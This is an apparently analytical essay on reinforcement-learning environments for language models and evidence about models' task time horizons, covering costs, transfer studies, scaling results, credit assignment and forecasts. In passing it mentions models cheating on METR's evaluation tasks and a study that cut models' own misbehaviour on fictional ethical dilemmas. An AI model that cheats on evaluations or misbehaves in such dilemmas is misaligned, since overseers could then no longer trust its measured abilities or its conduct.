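Suppliers of training environments include specialist start-ups and companies that previously sold mainly human-labelled data, such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing. AI developers also build environments themselves, partly to save money and partly to keep their training priorities secret. They also work with companies whose products they want models to use.

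Barber and Denain collected some typical prices:

- A task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. A very complex software task can cost $20,000, but this is rare.
- A copy of a website costs about $20,000, a figure they took from the research firm SemiAnalysis. One person mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack.
- A contract is often worth hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars per quarter.
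- Exclusive rights raise the price four or five times.

At $200 to $2,000 per task, a collection as large as DeepSeek-V3.2's would cost between $17 million and $171 million. A leading American company could afford that, but at that price developers have a strong reason to have models generate tasks instead.

The computation used to train on a task may cost more than the task itself. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that each attempt at a task will soon use 500,000 tokens, which cost $7.50 at $15 per million. With 64 attempts per task, one training run costs $480, and using the task in five runs costs $2,400. A faulty $200 task could therefore waste computation worth twelve times its price. Mechanize sells environments, so it benefits if customers pay for better ones, and its estimate depends heavily on the assumed number of tokens per attempt. But overall spending on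 computation does seem to be much larger than spending on tasks. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

The first tasks were in mathematics and coding, and business software has since become one of the main areas of growth. Suppliers build tasks such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and making slides. One founder said that maths tasks were easy to create but that training on them carried over less well to other abilities.

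### Transfer to unfamiliar tasks

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained small models in one environment at a time and tested them in five. The table gives the results in percentage points for a model with 7 billion parameters.

| Training environment | Gain in that environment | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop, an online shop | +57.9 | +4.8 |
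| SearchQA, questions answered with a search engine | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft, a game of crafting items | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld, household tasks described in text | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI, a simple grid world | +21.8 | −3.2 |

Skill carried over well between tasks in the same environment. Training only on the easier shopping tasks raised the model's score on the harder ones from 17.4% to 77.5%. Skill carried over only slightly between environments, and training in one sometimes lowered scores in another. Training in BabyAI, for example, reduced the model's shopping score from 28.6% to 10.3%. Training on a mixture of environments gave better overall results.

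Robots show a similar limit. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), increasing the number of practice scenes from one to 16, with the same object throughout, raised success in new scenes by 31 to 36.5 percentage points, depending on the method. With new objects, performance fell below that of the original model, although one of the two methods recovered as scenes were added. Practising with different objects worked better overall.

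Other experiments suggest that variety helps if it covers the right kinds of tasks. DeepSeek trained an early version of V3.2 only on the general tasks it had generated. That version improved substantially on three tests of tool use, with environments and tools that were not in its training. A model trained with reinforcement learning only on searching and coding did not improve on those tests.

*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared training on 25,000 real programming-contest problems with training on 20,000 generated problems of four kinds. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the generated problems did better on mathematics, which neither set covered, and was more likely to solve a coding problem at least once in ten attempts. The generated problems also differed from the real ones in ways other than variety, so the comparison doesn't isolate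 the effect of variety.

### Measuring the value of variety

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, separated three ways to enlarge a training set: adding environments, adding tasks, and making more attempts at each task. They varied one at a time over a 32-fold range and fitted the results to

L = K × D^(−α) + L∞

Here L is −log(success rate) on a separate test, D is the number of environments, tasks or attempts, and L∞ is the loss that remains however large D becomes. K sets the scale of the loss that more data can remove, and a larger α makes that loss shrink faster as D grows.

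The table uses their α values for an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and coding. The last column illustrates these values under the assumption that the model starts with a 50% success rate and could reach at most 80%.

| What doubles | α | Reduction in the removable loss | Success rate, up from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 25% | 56% |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 16% | 54% |
| Attempts per task | 0.11 | 7% | 52% |

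Adding environments helped most and adding repeated attempts helped least in all 21 combinations of model, training method and field that He and colleagues tried. The fields included software repair, web browsing and search. Adding tasks barely helped when there were few environments. In one comparison, two training runs that used the same amount of computation but divided it differently had success rates 14 percentage points apart.

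This is fairly strong support for Cotra's expectation that variety would matter, at least for models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. He et al. claim only that the ranking is robust, not the exact values. They also define an environment broadly, so changing the format of the test results can create a new one even if the project stays the same. When they separated these variants from new projects, apps and websites, the variants had an α of 0.28, about the same as extra tasks, while the new projects, apps and websites had an α of 0.44. A developer should therefore expect much less benefit from making a thousand minor variations of one website than from building many different websites.

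Too much generated material harmed performance, which began to collapse at about 9.4 generated environments for every real one, 3.4 generated tasks for every real task, or 1.4 generated attempts for every real attempt. Generation can therefore greatly expand a collection of real environments, but in these experiments it could not replace them entirely.

The choice of training environments may matter as well as their number. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that skills carried over better from environments that gave the model a lot of information to process and required more planning. Training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle on a grid, helped even in more realistic settings. The paper calls this evidence indicative rather than conclusive because it covers only a few kinds of environment.

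General Reasoning's model provides a larger but less controlled test. After 200 steps of reinforcement learning, its average score on 16 separate benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%, and it improved on 12 of them. But training also taught copies of the model to work in teams, and the company did not compare the result with training in fewer environments.

Good behaviour, like skill, can fail to generalise beyond the training tasks. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) reports experiments on older Claude models. Training directly on cases like those in a test improved the test score but made no difference in separate audits. Teaching a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked better, reducing its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is very different from facing the dilemma. These results concern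 behaviour rather than capability, but they are another reason not to rely on a test that resembles the training data.

### Patel's objection

Dwarkesh Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argues that the environment industry is evidence that human-level AI is not close. Companies pay for exercises that teach models to use a browser or build a financial model in Excel, whereas people don't need to practice on every piece of software they might use. Patel writes that this preparation is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that human-level AI is not imminent if they won't.

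Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI and other subjects, illustrates the problem with a conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was really a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. The researcher replied that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel argues that a laboratory doesn't want to build a training process for each small task, and then another when it prepares its slides differently. Human workers are valuable because they can pick up such tasks from a brief explanation or from experience.

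One possible answer is that teaching common skills once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn them separately. Patel accepts this for browsers and other common tools, but thinks most jobs depend heavily on knowledge specific to one company. Another answer is that companies only need to automate AI research, because the automated researchers could then work out how to make models learn on the job. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have failed to solve for decades. He adds that a company that expected this would not need to teach its models to make a consultant's slides.

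The remark about slides is weak evidence, since a company can sell a model that makes slides while also trying to automate research. Patel's main argument is stronger, but it leaves out an intermediate possibility, which a reader raised in reply to *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Pretraining on a huge variety of text gave models a general understanding of the world, and training in enough different environments might give them a general ability to act in it. Such a model could enter an unfamiliar workplace, work out what to do and keep notes, without any change to its parameters. The exercises would then teach it how to learn on the job.

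The transfer studies give this reply some support. Training carries over to unfamiliar settings, and more so when the training environments are more varied. But when Xi and colleagues trained in a single environment, the gains in other environments were much smaller, and none of these studies tested whether a model could learn a new job over several months. Patel's alternatives are therefore too stark, though the evidence falls well short of demonstrating the general learner that the reader had in mind.

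The same reader suggested that a large group of AI agents could learn quickly even if each one learned slowly. The agents could notice which skills they lacked, build environments to teach them, and train the next version of the model. They might need 1,000 times as much data as a person, but tens of thousands of copies could collect it. DeepSeek's method of turning failures at work into new exercises already partly resembles this, though people still choose which records to send in. The reader acknowledged that learning as a group would not work for skills such as winning a war, which nobody can practise 1,000 times in different places.

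### A test on paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests breadth by giving agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. An agent succeeds if evaluators judge its work at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

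This is rapid progress across varied work, and it is evidence that recent training has improved models at more than mathematics and code. But the best model still fell short of the professional on more than half of the projects. The index does not show what caused the improvement. Pretraining, the amount of computation, the length of training tasks and the variety of environments could all have contributed. A company could raise its model's score by teaching it each common kind of freelance work separately, as Patel describes, or by training it to adapt well to unfamiliar work.

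## From single answers to day-long tasks, 2024 to 2026

In early 2022, each training episode for an assistant was a single reply. Cotra had imagined episodes of many millions of timesteps, long enough for a model to carry out a whole scientific investigation. Developers have since made episodes far longer, but how close they are to the length Cotra imagined depends on the unit used to measure them.

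Recent reinforcement learning looks closest to the forecast recipe when attempts are measured in tokens. R1-Zero could write up to 65,536 tokens in one attempt, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi k1.5* (2025) describes attempts of up to 128,000 tokens. Mechanize expected attempts of half a million tokens to become normal soon. A token is about four characters of English, so a person would need about two million keystrokes to type half a million tokens, and Cotra counted each keystroke as a timestep.

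The episodes look much shorter when measured by the work involved. R1-Zero wrote its long answers to problems like those on the AIME, which gives students three hours for 15 questions, or 12 minutes each. *Odysseus* (2026) trains models to play games over more than 100 turns, about as many steps as WebGPT could take in 2021. At one second per timestep, a million of Cotra's timesteps would be 35 working days. Leading companies publish little about the length of their training tasks, so their longest episodes may be much longer than these.

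### One score for many actions

A long attempt usually receives a single score at the end. Suppose an agent makes 200 tool calls while repairing a program. It finds the fault on call 40, deletes a working function by mistake on call 90, restores it on call 120 and eventually passes the tests. Group-relative training, which compares each attempt's score with the group average, then makes all 200 calls more likely, including the deletion. *TRACE* (2026) points out that the final score can rank a successful attempt above failed ones but can't distinguish its useful tool calls from redundant or harmful ones.

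This is called the credit assignment problem. The problem goes away with enough attempts, because careless deletions turn up more often in failures than in successes. But long attempts are slow, so developers get few of them.

Suppose a developer's machines can run 512 attempts at once and update the model after each batch. The table excludes the time each update takes.

| | One-minute attempts | Eight-hour attempts |
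|---|---|---|
| Updates per day | 1,440 | 3 |
| Attempts per day | 737,280 | 1,536 |
| Most information from pass-or-fail scores | 737,280 bits | 1,536 bits |
| Time for 10,400 updates | 7 days | 9.5 years |

The first column is realistic, since each of R1-Zero's 10,400 updates used 512 attempts and took about 69 seconds. The last column shows why nobody could repeat that run with eight-hour attempts.

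A pass-or-fail score gives at most one bit of information, when the model succeeds half the time, and only 0.47 bits when it succeeds 10% of the time. An eight-hour attempt therefore gives no more information than a one-minute attempt, although it uses 480 times as much machine time. Using 480 times as many machines would allow the same number of attempts, but the model would still get only three updates a day. Each update would be less noisy, which helps up to a point.

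The outlook is better for tasks that take a person eight hours, because agents usually work several times faster than people. An agent that works four times faster would finish in two hours, allowing 12 updates a day, so 10,400 updates would take about 2.4 years. But waiting for the result can take longer than the work itself. MIT Technology Review, as summarised in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), cites choosing a new research direction as an example of work where success is slow to confirm and reinforcement learning is hard to apply.

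### Scoring the steps

Developers can get more information from each attempt by scoring its steps. One approach estimates the chance of success before and after each step and gives the step credit for the difference:

credit for a step = estimated chance of success after it − estimated chance before it

Suppose the agent starts with a 30% chance of repairing the program. Finding the fault raises this to 70%, a bad edit lowers it to 40%, a better edit raises it to 90%, and passing the tests makes it 100%. Each step receives credit for the change in probability, so the four steps get +0.4, −0.3, +0.5 and +0.1. The credits add up to 0.7, which is the final result minus the original estimate, but the bad edit has its own negative score. *TRACE* assigns credit to each tool call, because each call changes the information available to the agent.

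Estimating the agent's chance of success after each step is difficult. A developer could save the agent's situation after each step, continue from there many times and count the successes, but a task that takes hours already requires too much computation, and this multiplies it. Training a second model, called a process reward model, to judge progress takes less computation. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that do long tasks, cites several attempts at this, including one that scores the steps of software work against rubrics. These models have the same weaknesses as other learned rewards. A step that only looks promising earns credit immediately, and the penalty falls on whichever later step reveals the problem.

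Comparisons between single steps are also noisy. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore mixes the two kinds of credit:

credit = (1 − m) × credit for the whole attempt + m × credit for the step

The share m varies from step to step with the model's uncertainty about what to write, measured as the average of −log(probability) over the step's tokens. This average is 0.11 if the model gave each token a 90% chance and 1.61 if it gave each a 20% chance. The assumption is that a step with higher uncertainty is more likely to have been a real decision. The measure adds almost no computation, since the model has already calculated these probabilities. The method had the highest average success rate of those compared on simulated household tasks and online shopping, with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Those tasks are far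 shorter than a day's work, so the result is only weak evidence about long tasks.

### Practising part of a task

Long tasks also produce few successes to learn from. If a task has 20 stages and the model gets through each one 80% of the time, it completes the whole task only 1.2% of the time (0.8^20). A group of 16 attempts then has about a 17% chance of including at least one success, and the model learns nothing from groups without any.

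Developers can start the model partway through the task. With only the last five stages left, it succeeds 33% of the time, which is often enough to learn from. Once it has improved, they move the starting point earlier, until it does the whole task. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) uses a similar training sequence, which it calls "reverse-to-forward". The principle is that skill at the simpler parts of a problem makes the whole easier to learn.

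The developer needs a good starting point for each stage, perhaps from an earlier successful attempt or a person's work. Recreating that starting point is simple for software, where a program can restore a folder of files exactly, but much harder when the task involves other people or a laboratory. The model also gets less practice at recovering from its own bad early decisions, because somebody else has already made good ones.

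### Summaries in place of a longer memory

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. An agent that keeps opening files and running programs eventually fills its context. It can then write a summary of its progress, discard the older material and carry on.

If the context holds 128,000 tokens and each summary takes 8,000, the agent has room for 120,000 new tokens after each summary, and a run of two million tokens would require 16 summaries. *Scaling LLM Multi-turn RL with End-to-end Summarization-based Context Management* (2025) trains the summaries along with the rest of the agent's work. If a summary omits that a repair has already failed, the agent may waste an hour trying it again and fail the task, and training then makes such summaries less likely. A related method, context folding, has the agent handle a subtask separately and keep only a short account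 of the result.

Summaries do the same job as the long-term store in Cotra's sketch of Alex, but in text that people can read. They allow longer episodes but don't make them easier to learn from, because the final score still has to reflect everything the model did, and now also whether each of 16 summaries kept the right details.

### Letting attempts finish at different times

Some attempts at a task take much longer than others. Suppose eight attempts run at the same time, each on its own machine, and seven finish within an hour while the last takes eight hours. If the developer waits for the last one before updating the model, the machines are in use for at most 15 of the 64 machine-hours available and idle for more than three-quarters of the time.

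The usual remedy is to start new attempts as soon as old ones finish and update the model whenever enough results have come in. *Kimi k1.5* sets a token limit for each round of training, saves the attempts that reach the limit and resumes them in the next round, so a long attempt doesn't hold up the others.

This raises the number of updates but creates two problems. An attempt that takes eight hours may begin under one version of the model and finish dozens of versions later. Training can partly correct for the difference by comparing how likely the old and new versions were to take each action, but the correction becomes less reliable as the versions drift apart. The second problem is that quick attempts finish first. Unless the developer allows for this, the model learns mostly from tasks and strategies that finish early, even though the training is meant to teach it to do long tasks.

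### METR's time horizon

The best-known evidence that models can do longer tasks comes from the evaluator METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. It measures what the finished model can do. It does not measure how long the model's training episodes were, or how long the model can keep running. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

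1. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For some tasks it relies on estimates.
2. It runs each model six times on every task, checks for cheating and records how often the model succeeds.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task.
4. It finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

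P(success) = σ( b × log₂(h / t) )

where σ is the same function that reward models use, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls with length. Take a model with a one-hour horizon and suppose that b is 0.6. It would succeed on 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. It would reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

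In March 2025, the best public model had a horizon of about an hour. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, reached 4 hours 49 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted in January 2026 that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, but by March she thought that was much too conservative. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Cotra's January forecast now looks quite good, though the change of tasks makes the comparison inexact.

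### The limits of the measure

These figures are much less precise than they look. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and for Opus 4.6 from 5.3 to 66 hours. The main cause was a lack of long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the set that METR (2026) introduced in January took a person eight hours or more, and by May METR was warning that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November tasks include longer ones, but most of their human times are estimates, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

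METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The check did not test whether METR hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, which is another possible source of error.

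Each doubling of the time horizon may not represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models, and that difficulty rises steadily after that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

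METR warns against reading too much into its numbers. Its human testers come to each task with little background, like a new employee or a freelancer, so someone who knows the project would often be faster. Most of its tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. In a list of limitations that METR published, one of the original study's main contributors gives horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. The same list includes the point that developers can train models on any task a computer can grade. A benchmark made of such tasks will therefore tend to overstate models' abilities, unless its tasks are more realistic than those companies use for training.

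Ordinary work seems considerably harder. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original ones. Faisal reports that Ramez Naam, an author and investor, used data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate real-world horizons of 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google at 80% reliability. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times longer. METR's new tests of judgment also suggest this difficulty. When METR asked models to design evaluations that its researchers could use, the researchers considered none of the evaluations useful.

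### Very large tasks that are easy to check

Models do far better on some work than METR's figures suggest. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considered software tasks that are easy to check and require few new ideas. He put the 50% horizon of public models on these tasks somewhere between a month and several years as of 1 March 2026. He thought this was about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks, though he had earlier expected a factor of about four.

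Greenblatt's evidence included a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. A compiler translates code into instructions a computer can run. He also had models work on two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years, and they did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One result rivalled a large commercial program in some respects, but it had bugs and missing features. The code was poor, and Greenblatt had to remind the models of their priorities and nudge them to continue. He had also spent an hour or two writing instructions. These are one researcher's impressions of a few unnamed projects.

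Greenblatt's explanation is that a model can write tests and then keep improving its program against them. Suppose a project takes 1,000 steps and the model has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each one. Its chance of finishing is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If tests catch 99% of these mistakes in time to fix them, the rate of fatal mistakes falls to 0.01% and the chance of finishing rises to about 90%, even though the model is no better at any single step.

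In early 2025, AI Futures Project noted that people did better on hard tasks when given more time, while models' scores soon stopped rising. Greenblatt's projects suggest that extra time now helps models more on tasks where they can check their own work. He thinks being able to check matters more while a model is working than while it is being trained. He says models do much worse on tasks that a company can grade but the model can't easily check, and only somewhat worse still on tasks that nobody can easily grade.

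A large project of this kind probably isn't one long task, though. METR wouldn't count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could do one each. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a problem that only makes sense to someone who remembers the earlier ones. If a model can fix a program's 1,000 failing tests one by one, the project is much like the maths problems.

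Greenblatt accepts part of this. He writes that a lot of software is a large number of separate things that need doing, and that programs built around difficult algorithms, or with many parts running at once, are much harder to build piece by piece. Even the easier projects don't split completely, since a repair in one place can break something elsewhere, but the model can detect this by running the tests, so it needn't keep the whole program in mind. In his own trial on AI research, models had to improve something that experts had already optimised, and they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue. A horizon of months therefore seems to depend on work that divides into checkable pieces, and most of Cotra's scientific investigation does not divide that way.

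### Long training or short training that generalises

None of this shows how models learned to do longer tasks. Developers may have trained them on long tasks, or on short ones that taught skills that carry over.

The timing is some evidence that reinforcement learning contributed. METR's time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and faster from 2024. Epoch AI found that several measures of capability sped up at about the time the first reasoning models appeared, but cautioned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks that are harder to check. METR suggested that training models to take many actions in a row, with rewards for the outcome, could explain the faster growth. But companies also changed many other things in those years. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, observed that progress that year had been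 perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps despite much more reinforcement learning.

Even if reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, the training episodes need not have been long. R1-Zero learned to check and correct itself on short maths problems, a habit that is also useful in month-long projects. The number of updates in training also makes it very unlikely that models got most of their practice on day-long tasks. Greenblatt says that reinforcement learning generally can't use as many resources per attempt as customers use on their largest jobs, but that it may not be hard for skills learned on smaller tasks to transfer to larger ones.

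The most plausible account is that models learn most of their skills from prediction and short tasks, practice less on tasks lasting perhaps minutes or hours, and use tests, notes and summaries to extend those skills to longer tasks. This resembles the mixture of short and long tasks in Cotra's 2020 forecast, where even a few long attempts could matter. A clear test would be to train two copies of a model with the same computing power, one on tasks of up to an hour and the other on tasks of up to a day, and compare them on week-long projects. No one has published such an experiment at the scale of a leading model.

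The answer matters most for work that a model can't check as it goes. If models can learn research judgment only from the outcomes of long projects, developers will need long training episodes after all, and they will get few updates from them.

### What AI 2027 assumes

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a training process much like the recipe. Its fictional company pays people to record themselves doing long tasks, then trains a model almost continuously by reinforcement learning on a growing collection of games, coding challenges and research tasks.

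The group described real training at that time as less ambitious, roughly guessing that 90% of training tasks were next-token prediction, 9% were simple coding problems or short essays, and 1% were everything else. It doubted that companies could close the gap just by adding long tasks, because playing a billion ten-hour video games would take ten billion hours, and that many games don't exist. It still expected companies to add long tasks, while also making models learn more from each example.

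AI Futures Project assumes that a lack of practice on long tasks held models back in 2025, but that models can eventually do without most of that practice. It argues that people manage twenty-year projects by dividing them into smaller goals and using general skills such as planning, organising and learning new skills when necessary. A model with these skills would need fewer new abilities to go from year-long tasks to hundred-thousand-year tasks than from one-second tasks to day-long ones, so horizons would grow faster and faster.

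They asked forecasters and experts how quickly horizons would double and how long a horizon a "superhuman coder" would need, but did not simulate the training itself. One expert's central guess for the required horizon was six weeks, with an 80% range from 16 to 4,000 hours. Eli, the group's own forecaster, gave a range that extended to 1,200 years because he suspected that a model might need an enormous horizon on METR's tasks to do a few months of real work. Naam, whose figures give that suspicion some support, argues that the original scenario overstates real-world capability more than a hundredfold.

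The results depend heavily on whether successive doublings get easier. A horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, is about 6.2 doublings from 27 hours. At a steady 3.6 months each, those doublings would take about 22 months. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, they would take 17 months, and the horizon would pass any length within three years. If each took 10% more, they would take 29 months. AI Futures Project's later timelines model has a similar parameter, and METR notes in its list of limitations that there is little data for it. Changing this parameter can move the model's forecast for the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.
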